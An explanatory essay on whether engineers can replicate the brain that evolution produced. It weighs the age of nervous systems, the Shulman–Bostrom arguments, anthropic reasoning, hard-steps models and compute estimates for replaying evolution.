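# Can machines replicate a brain that took a billion years to evolve, and how much of it would have to be copied?

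## The question, and four things that "replicating a brain" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people and other animals do with their brains. The human brain is the usual standard for such a machine to match, and it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Some people conclude that nobody will repeat in a few decades a job that took a billion years. Others argue that engineers can do the same work faster because they have plans and foresight, which evolution lacks.

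According to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Why our brain is the most intelligent machine of all*, vertebrates with complex brains appeared around 500 million years ago, while modern AI research began only in the 1950s. Readers can take the long span of brain evolution as a measure of how hard the problem is or of how slowly evolution works.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* applies the same dispute to flying machines. Its sceptic argues that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce, so it is presumptuous to forecast human flight from the date when engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The essay's historical data count against the sceptic, because the engine milestone was a good guide to when people flew. But flight is only one technology, and the two camps disagree about whether intelligence resembles it in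 the relevant respect.

### What "a billion years" covers

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold "a billion years of experience" about the world. The neuroscientist Zador quotes the passage with approval in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Taken literally, a billion years is longer than brains have existed but much shorter than the history of life. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dates the last ancestor shared by all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago. That ancestor already had some 2,600 proteins, so life is older still. Animals appeared more than three billion years later. "If we go back a billion years, we see no brains at all," the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said in a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence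 may not be artificial*. Nautilus writes that evolution took 3.2 billion years to create Einstein, but for most of that time no organism had nerve cells.

The first neurons probably appeared in the ancestor of the eumetazoans, the branch of animals that includes jellyfish, worms, insects and vertebrates but not sponges. *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, gives this as the prevailing view and dates it to around 600 million years ago. Comb jellies also have neurons, but *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* notes that nobody is sure whether these share an origin with those of other animals.

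Estimates of the date differ by more than a hundred million years. Biologists use a molecular clock, which means they count the genetic differences between living species and use fossils to convert them into time. The conversion needs a maximum age for the group, usually taken from a rock bed that ought to have preserved it but contains no trace of it. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, based their maximum age for the eumetazoans on the Weng'an fossils of China, which are about 587 million years old, and estimated an origin between 587 and 580 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, examined a Mongolian bed with similar preservation and similar microfossils. That bed also contains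 no definite animals, even though it formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed, so their absence from Weng'an is weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. With older maximum ages, the same clock dates the origin of the eumetazoans to roughly 709 to 745 million years ago.

The Mongolian fossils are a good reason to distrust the younger dates, but the older dates depend just as much on the choice of maximum age. By either set of dates, "a billion years" overstates the age of nervous systems.

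The later milestones are less disputed. Carlisle and colleagues put the origin of the vertebrates at 504 to 510 million years ago. Zador dates the origin of placental mammals to about 100 million years ago, and by then the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, already had its basic organisation. *A timescale for placental mammal diversification* supports a somewhat later origin, in the Late Cretaceous, which ended 66 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* is a few hundred thousand years old, less than a thousandth of the time since the first neurons.

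Zador infers from this that language and reason may be fairly easy to add once the older machinery works, and that the gap between a mouse and a human may be smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave a similar opinion in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

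The inference is weaker than it looks, because the timeline records how long each step took for lineages that already had all the earlier ones. Engineers need not take the steps in that order, and they haven't. Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. By the time of Sutton's interview, as Patel pointed out, language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while robots still could not keep up with a squirrel in a tree.

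### Brains, networks and arithmetic

A brain works through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, strongly or weakly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. The genome, an organism's complete DNA, carries the inherited instructions for growing the brain. The human genome is about 3 billion nucleotides, or DNA letters, long. There are four kinds of nucleotide, so each one carries two bits, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes, vastly less than a list of the brain's connections would need.

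An artificial neural network is a program, loosely based on the brain, in which many simple units each add up numbers from other units and pass on a result. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, and most of them are connection strengths. Zador notes that if every unit connects to every other, a network of *N* units has *N* thresholds and *N*² connection strengths. A network of a thousand units therefore has 1,001,000 parameters.

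Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs improve. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of recorded human text and other data. Engineers measure the total work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. This is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Scientific American has estimated that the brain performs at least a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second, assuming that every synapse handles one pulse each second. At that rate, a brain would perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, which is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. The estimate also assumes that pulses at synapses are all the computing a brain does.

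"Learning" is the word most likely to mislead. Neuroscientists use it for a lasting change in behaviour that results from an animal's own experience, while engineers use it for any way of getting regularities from data into a network's parameters. An animal inherits many regularities through its genome, which is not called learning, but a network that starts from random numbers has to get all of them in training. Zador suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for the standard method of training on labelled examples.

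### One squirrel, four targets

A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) tested free-ranging fox squirrels on artificial branches. The squirrels chose their take-off points by weighing the gap's width against the branch's flexibility, and flexibility counted about six times as much. Five squirrels then leapt from a steel beam nearly three times as flexible as anything in the earlier trials. They at first missed their mark by up to half a body length but improved within five attempts, mostly by changing their take-off speed. None fell, because a squirrel that lands badly can swing over or under the perch and recover.

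Hunt and colleagues think that the animal's physical capabilities may be innate, while it probably learns about the branches by trial and error. So an engineer has several different things to copy.

One meaning is a *structural copy*, a machine that reproduces the wiring and dynamics of a brain. For a squirrel, this would mean mapping the neurons and synapses of one particular animal and simulating them. The copy would include whatever that squirrel had learned, including the layout of the branches in its own trees. Even a perfectly faithful copy could miss every landing if the simulation ran a hundred times slower than the animal.

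A *copy of the learning method* would learn by the rules a brain uses but start without the brain's acquired knowledge. A six-legged robot would qualify if it corrected its take-off speed from its landing errors by the same rule as the five squirrels. It would not have the squirrels' wiring or instincts, and it would presumably fall often at first.

A *copy of the inborn endowment* starts with the drives, reflexes and biases that an animal has at birth. Newborn squirrels cannot leap between trees, so even a perfect copy of one could not do so until it had matured and practised. Zador uses the squirrel to show how little animals depend on learning, but its first three months, about eight million seconds, leave time for a good deal of practice. His colt, which walks within hours, is a better example. So is the newborn zebra that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes in a 2025 post reprinted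 by MarketNews. It runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, too soon to have learned how from scratch.

A *match in performance* requires only that the machine do what the animal or person can do, by whatever internal means. Salto, a one-legged hopping robot, partly achieves this. In *Monopedal robot branch-to-branch leaping and landing inspired by squirrel balance control*, Yim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it a gripping foot and a squirrel's technique of pushing harder with the leg or crouching when a landing goes long or short. It made 25 of 30 leaps from one pipe to another, according to Science News' *A hopping robot shows off its squirrel-like skills*. In most of them it swung over or under the pipe, and twice it landed balanced upright. Yim said that it was "definitely not able to do what a squirrel can do just yet", but the success it has doesn't depend on copying a squirrel's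 wiring, learning rules or drives. Matching human performance is a much harder target to define, because someone has to decide which abilities count and at what level.

Zador would object that performance cannot be separated from structure so easily. In his view, "general intelligence" is a misleading name for a specialised set of human capacities, and only a machine with a structure like a brain's could match them. He gives the example of the aeroplane, which flies faster and higher than any bird and carries more cargo, but cannot dive into the water after a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. His objection is fair for a machine that has to do everything a person does, but much weaker for one that has to do only some of it. Language models, which don't have a brain's layout, can do many more things now than they could in 2019.

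Some people disagree about AI because they have different targets in mind. Sutton objects to how large language models learn. He calls them a dead end because they learn from records of what people did, not from the consequences of their own actions. Patel replies by pointing to their performance in mathematics, and says that the thing to explain is how humans came to make semiconductors and go to the moon. A model could meet Patel's standard for performance even if it completely failed Sutton's standard for learning.

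### Possible in principle, feasible soon

Whether a machine could ever meet each target is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to build that machine in the coming years or decades.

People who think it is possible for a machine to replicate a brain usually assume that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can compute whatever in its workings matters for intelligence. In the talk that the Harvard Gazette covered, Agüera y Arcas went further and said that brains literally are computers. Dualists reject this assumption because they hold that the mind is not physical. The physicist Roger Penrose also rejects it, arguing that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can carry out.

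Granting the assumption doesn't tell us when such a machine will be built. In the 1970s Moravec argued that what AI lacked was raw computing power, perhaps by a factor of a million. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replies that with the ideas of the day even a billionfold increase might not be enough. Yet the memo also maintains that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. On that view, the machine was already possible, but nobody could say when it would come. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, had been less careful, predicting in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The prediction failed, which showed that Simon was wrong about the timing but not that such machines were impossible.

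The two inferences from evolution also bear on different questions. A blind process produced intelligence, which is a reason to think that producing it is possible. Predicting when engineers will succeed also requires knowing how much of evolution's work they can skip. The billion years, or the 600 or 700 million, are meant to show that success is far off, and they would if a year of evolution corresponded to some known amount of engineering. Nobody knows how to make that conversion for brains, and the sceptic's guess at it for flight was badly wrong.

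## The argument that engineers can do what evolution did

Optimists argue that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan, and so should need far less time. Moravec made this argument in 1976, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* He wrote that the several examples of evolved intelligence should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Birds, bats and insects had similarly shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people learned to fly.

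The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity*: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could produce it, people can too, before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, barring a catastrophe or a decision not to build such a machine. He judged intelligence purely by behaviour, so the machine would have to match human performance.

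Chalmers recognized that critics could resist the argument by saying that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore wrote into both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who credits our brains to extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise rather than the second. This makes the argument tidier but gives no evidence against luck. Chalmers simply found the premise plausible. He was more guarded about dates, because every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

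### Two arguments in one

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that Chalmers's second premise can rest on two quite different ideas. One is that intelligence cannot be a very hard problem if a blind process solved it. They call this the argument from problem difficulty, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
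3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The engineers may use any method. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise, are willing to grant the last, and think the second and third need a lot of work.

The other idea is to run evolution again on a computer. A genetic algorithm makes many variants of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be fast enough for engineers to use this method to repeat, on a human timescale, the natural selection that led to us. They would not need to understand intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take more computing than another century of steady hardware progress would supply, unless better search methods eliminated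 most of the computing needed.

Both arguments depend on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if Hard Intelligence were true, we should expect no intelligent life anywhere unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

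Because of an observation selection effect, human existence may be much weaker evidence about how hard it was for humans to evolve than Moravec and Chalmers supposed. Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, everyone who is around to ask the question will find that it evolved on their own planet.

The presence of birds, bats and insects on Earth is evidence that flight is easy to evolve, because people could presumably have evolved on a planet without any of these flying animals. The presence of human intelligence isn't the same kind of evidence, because only a planet where it evolved would have people to notice it.

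### Ten rooms or a thousand

How much less we can learn from it depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them, who knows all this, discovers that her room is among the first ten. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

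Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, here everyone God created. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1 in 100, if it landed tails. Seeing her number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101, about 99%.

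Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), her own existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before she sees her number she should think tails a hundred times as likely. Her number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as before. The two factors cancel, so she should give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each.

In the case of evolution, planets take the place of rooms. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so the fact that we evolved doesn't help us choose between the scenarios. Other facts can still help. Suppose echolocation, the bat's way of finding objects by their echoes, arises either on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely.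 Observers don't need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

SIA gives a far more extreme result. Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us as Hard Intelligence would, so SIA makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely if the two start out equally likely. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Non-hard Intelligence would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ times as likely.

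If intelligence evolved very fast everywhere, however, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years, so SIA may favour a moderate difficulty over none. It still leaves almost no room for Hard Intelligence. This conclusion relies on almost no biology, so the evidence from fossils and living animals hardly matters to someone who accepts SIA, though everyone else still needs to examine it. SIA also has consequences that are difficult to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

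### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the useful evidence is whatever observers did not need in order to exist. They needed intelligence to evolve in their own ancestors, but not in any other branch of the tree of life. When separate lineages evolve the same trait independently, it is called convergent evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom find several cases of it among clever animals.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestor we share with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, with no training in the task, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.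 The ancestor we share with elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors, and one review ranks them with the non-human great apes.

Evolution got from a primitive nervous system to complex learning and tool use more than once, which is good evidence against any theory on which that development required an extremely improbable event. Hard Intelligence could be true in many ways, and each one that this evidence rules out makes it less likely overall.

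But these animals share more than they seem to. They all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the origin of neurons could itself have been extremely unlikely. Eyes evolved many times with very different anatomy, yet all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of that wormlike ancestor could likewise have made intelligence possible in both octopuses and people. If the neurons of comb jellies turn out to have evolved separately from ours, which biologists still dispute, the origin of neurons will seem much less unlikely.

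Clever behaviour may also come from a brain design that cannot be developed much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess but were no use as a basis for anything else. An octopus brain could be a similar dead end.

The largest gap in the evidence from convergence is at the human level, which no second species has reached. This is weak evidence that the level is hard to reach if the first species to arrive usually shuts out the rest, as may be the case. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user, and no other hominid of our kind survives. If this pattern is typical, observers will find themselves alone even where the last step is easy. Convergence therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how intelligence evolved from the level of worms to that of crows, but very little about how it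 evolved from there to the human level.

### Hard steps and picked locks

The timing of evolution offers another way to avoid the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and that the Sun's total lifetime is about 10 billion years. The two figures differ by only a factor of two, although one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars.

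Carter compared the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about the same time, that would be a coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, intelligence never evolves on most planets before their star dies, and on the few where it does, it tends to evolve late. Carter preferred the last possibility, which implies that intelligent life is rare.

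Carter explained the rarity by "hard steps". His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". He had first proposed only one or two, naming the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Later climate models suggested that the Earth would become uninhabitable in only about a billion years, long before the Sun dies. That meant humans had arrived closer to the end of the habitable period than he had assumed, which allowed for more hard steps.

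The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom reproduce. Someone has one hour to open five locks in sequence by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful run the times, in order of length, were 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened faster than the three hard ones, which all took about the same time. Even a lock that took a million years on average would look like one of those three, because we would hear about it only if someone had opened it within the hour.

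This happens because a hard step is about equally likely to succeed at any moment in the available time. On planets where *n* hard steps all succeed, their dates fall at random across the habitable period and divide it into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, the last of which is the time remaining after the final step. If 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion years remain, all the steps were complete within the first 80% of the period, and the chance of finishing that early is 0.8 to the power *n*. This is 21% for seven steps, as Hanson calculated, about 1% for 20 steps, and about one in five billion for 100 steps. The timing therefore rules out theories in which intelligence required a long series of improbable steps.

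It also limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other four are equally likely to have fallen at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million is then about 4 × 6/4,400, or roughly half a percent.

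This is less reassuring for engineers than it sounds, because the model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, just before human-level thought, would fit the timing. The limit is also much looser over longer periods. On the same assumptions, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of the other four steps fell in the 600 million years since the first neurons.

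Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that the timing of evolution would not reveal. Most planets might quickly evolve a nervous system, but usually one that cannot develop very far and that fills every niche where a better one might have arisen. Intelligence would then be rare, yet on the few planets where it did arise, its evolution would seem to have gone smoothly.

Carter's conclusion is also sensitive to its assumptions. According to Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, a Bayesian study of the timing of four transitions, from the origin of life to intelligence, found, as Carter did, that intelligent life is rare. That result would not hold if life had begun twice on Earth, or within about 10 million years of the planet becoming habitable.

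### Were there any hard steps?

Few biologists or Earth historians had taken part in this debate. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

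Mills and colleagues reply that an event can look unique without being unlikely, because sometimes the other cases have vanished. Plants owe their chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that capture sunlight, to an ancient merger with a bacterium, and biologists widely regarded that merger as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium between 90 and 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species of *Paulinella*, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If this small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the merger had happened twice.

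In other cases the first arrival may have prevented a second, by taking all the space or by changing the planet. Early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have shut out their rivals too. They also doubt that our intelligence was a separate leap, because nearly every ability behind human technology has some precursor in other animals.

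They also have a good answer to Carter's question of why we came so late, a delay he said was hard to explain. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago. People therefore could not have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves.

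Removing Carter's reason for believing in hard steps does not show that there were none. A window that opened 400 million years ago explains why humans did not appear earlier, but not whether they were likely to appear once it opened. Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. They offer an alternative and propose to test it by looking for oxygen and other signs of advanced life on planets around other stars.

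Hanson answered Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post updated in 2025. He grants that any one of the steps might have been delayed until conditions were right. But without hard steps, he cannot explain why the gaps between the steps are all of similar length, or why that length is also about the time the Earth has left. By Mills and colleagues' figures, the gaps average 0.84 billion years, and about a billion years remain.

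The even spacing is real, but I would not put much weight on it. There are only five dates, and some researchers use even spacing to decide which steps belong on the list, so the regularity is partly a product of their selection. The hard-steps model also predicts equal gaps only as an average over many planets. On any one planet with five hard steps, the gaps should be less regular than Earth's, with a standard deviation of about 85% of their mean, whereas the figure for Earth is between 25% and 50%.

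Hanson also asks why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere if nothing on the way to humanity was improbable. Mills and colleagues note that astronomers have searched for only a tiny fraction of the possible signals, so the lack of a detection may not need much explanation.

Other reactions are mixed. The cosmologist Paul Davies called the case "far from proven either way" in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025). Andrew Watson, who studies the Earth's oceans and atmosphere, accepts that the environment caused delays but wants to add them to the hard-steps model rather than abandon it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) describes the hard-steps idea as "forcefully challenged" and models the spread of alien machines without it.

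Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original pair. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in both cases the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. They use game theory to argue that evolution can easily stray from the narrow path to such a system. They present this as a conjecture and do not measure how improbable either transition was.

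Most of this dispute concerns steps that AI engineers do not have to take. Computers run on electricity, so their makers do not need to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell, however lucky Earth was that these evolved. Luck matters to engineers only where it affected the evolution of the nervous system and what came after it. The evidence from octopuses and crows about this stage is fairly encouraging, but there is almost no evidence about the final step to human thought.

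### From evolution to engineers

Even if evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, that would mean only that most planets with life produce it when evolution has billions of years and a world full of organisms to experiment with. Engineers have neither, so the argument needs some reason to think that people search much better than natural selection does. Shulman and Bostrom insist that this reason must come from outside the argument, which would otherwise be circular.

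Chalmers's reason is that people are intelligent and evolution is not. But people have had that advantage on every problem they have failed to solve, so it doesn't show by itself that foresight can make up for a shortage of time in building a mind. Moravec's comparison with flight adds one encouraging case. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that enough confidence in engineers would make an argument about evolution unnecessary, because we would expect engineers to succeed even at things that are extremely difficult for evolution.

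Progress in AI up to 2026 has supplied much of the outside support that the argument once lacked. Language models can now do a large share of the mathematics, programming and writing that educated people do. Engineers achieved this within decades through machine learning, one of the routes Chalmers had listed, without rerunning evolution or copying a brain neuron by neuron. The observation selection effect doesn't undermine this evidence, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not their language models had worked.

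The models are also evidence against Hard Intelligence, the view that workable designs are rare and that no smooth path leads to them. Engineers have found several workable designs, and the results have generally improved as they trained larger networks on more data. A defender of Hard Intelligence can answer that these networks learned from text that people wrote, so their makers started with a product of the intelligence that evolution had found by luck. This is a serious answer, because if symbolic language was one of the great bottlenecks, as Prokopenko and colleagues propose, engineers could skip it by training their models on a language that already existed.

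Evidence from the machines themselves now matters more than the argument from evolution in judging whether machines can match the brain's performance. That evidence helps much less in judging whether engineers can copy the brain's structure or learning method, because language models don't have a brain's wiring or, as far as anyone knows, its way of learning. Anyone who expects those copies soon still needs a reason to think that engineers can find what evolution built into the brain or read it off the brain itself.

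## How much searching evolution did, and whether it must be repeated

The number of years evolution took is a poor measure of how hard the brain was to produce. Natural selection works only as fast as animals breed and die. At 25 years to a generation, our ancestors have gone through about 240,000 generations in the 6 million years since they separated from those of chimpanzees. A genetic algorithm that tested a new generation of small programs every tenth of a second would get through as many in under seven hours. That would not produce a human mind, because the work is in the testing, and a program as complex as an ape would take far longer to test.

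Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence during those years either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection often works against intelligence. A cleverer brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much selection comes from unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Lineages also get stuck with designs that no small change improves, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring.

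A better measure is the amount of search, meaning how many variants evolution tried and how much work each trial took. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Baum argued that evolution cannot have relied on brute force. A genome as long as ours has about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible sequences, so even 10⁴⁰ creatures would have tried practically none of them.

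Most of those creatures were microbes, which have no neurons, so an attempt to evolve an artificial mind can probably leave them out. In the remaining trials, running the brain takes the most computation, because each candidate has to develop, learn and behave before it can be scored. The usual estimates therefore multiply the number of neurons alive at one time by the operations needed to simulate each neuron for a second, and by the number of seconds.

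### Flies and worms

Shulman and Bostrom start with the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects. They assume each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which is generous because most insects are smaller. That gives 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ humans, and their neurons made up less than a ten-millionth of that total.

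The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its detail matters. A model that lumps neurons together might need only 1 to 10 FLOP/s for each, while a very simple model of a single neuron takes about 1,000. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million, and a model that also divides the cell into many compartments can take 10¹⁰. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year.

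The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom does not. With the cheapest neurons, the sum is:

10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10⁹ (the speed-up) = 10³⁴ FLOP/s

This is a thousand times their lower figure, which is the result one gets by double-counting the saving from the model that needs the least computation. The correction strengthens their argument that another century of hardware progress would not be enough. At the rate they give, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century would take the fastest computer of the day from 10¹⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP/s. That would just reach the published minimum but would be only a thousandth of the corrected one.

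Over the 3 × 10⁷ seconds of a year, the whole replay would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

The best-known estimate of evolution's total computation comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). This draft report forecasts when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared the computation that training might need with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Her *evolution anchor* assumes that training would take as much computation as all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

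She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons, and performed 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, nervous systems would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s between them:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The dispute about when neurons first appeared hardly affects the estimate. Moving the date from 580 to 745 million years ago raises the total by less than a third, while the computation needed to simulate a neuron is uncertain by a factor of ten billion.

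Cotra's total is close to the corrected minimum from Shulman and Bostrom, but this is weak confirmation because both figures assume that simulating a neuron takes little compute. If neurons have to be simulated with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, Shulman and Bostrom's minimum rises more than a millionfold.

### Why a chemical reaction is not a FLOP

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, arrived at a much larger number by counting each making or breaking of a chemical bond as one "bio-op." They divided the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight that photosynthesis captures by the energy of a chemical bond, and concluded that living things perform 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops per second. Over the 4 billion years of life on Earth, that comes to between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵² bio-ops.

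Most of these bonds form and break in leaves, microbes and guts, where the product is sugar or a new cell, not the result of a calculation. Bio-ops also have no fixed conversion rate to FLOP. For a single human brain, Lloyd and Reilly get about 10¹⁹ operations a second if they count every molecule that carries a signal across a synapse, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ if they count each firing of a neuron or synapse, and a few times 10¹² if they count the information in the pulses.

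They also contrast evolution's 10⁵⁰ bio-ops with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of data used to train a large language model, and suggest it may be too soon to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated as natural intelligence. But this compares a number of operations with an amount of data, and most of the operations had nothing to do with brains.

### What a rerun would cost

Repeating evolution would require simulating the animals' environment as well as every neuron. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects several estimates of how much computation the environment would take. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine with a peak of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running them for the whole evolutionary period would take about 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹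 FLOP respectively, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

One game world would not hold 10²¹ worms, however. If engineers used as much computation to simulate the surroundings as the nervous systems, each worm's share of the surroundings would be 10⁴ FLOP/s, about a fifty-millionth of what a game of Minecraft uses. The blogger Meandering Moose instead proposed simulating the molecules, at one operation per atom per second, which would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP in total. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one operation per atom is far too few and that the blogger's allowance for everything other than people is arbitrary.

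Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such detail. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to breed intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature would. This is plausible, but nobody has yet bred a general intelligence in any environment, so how simple the environment can be is unknown.

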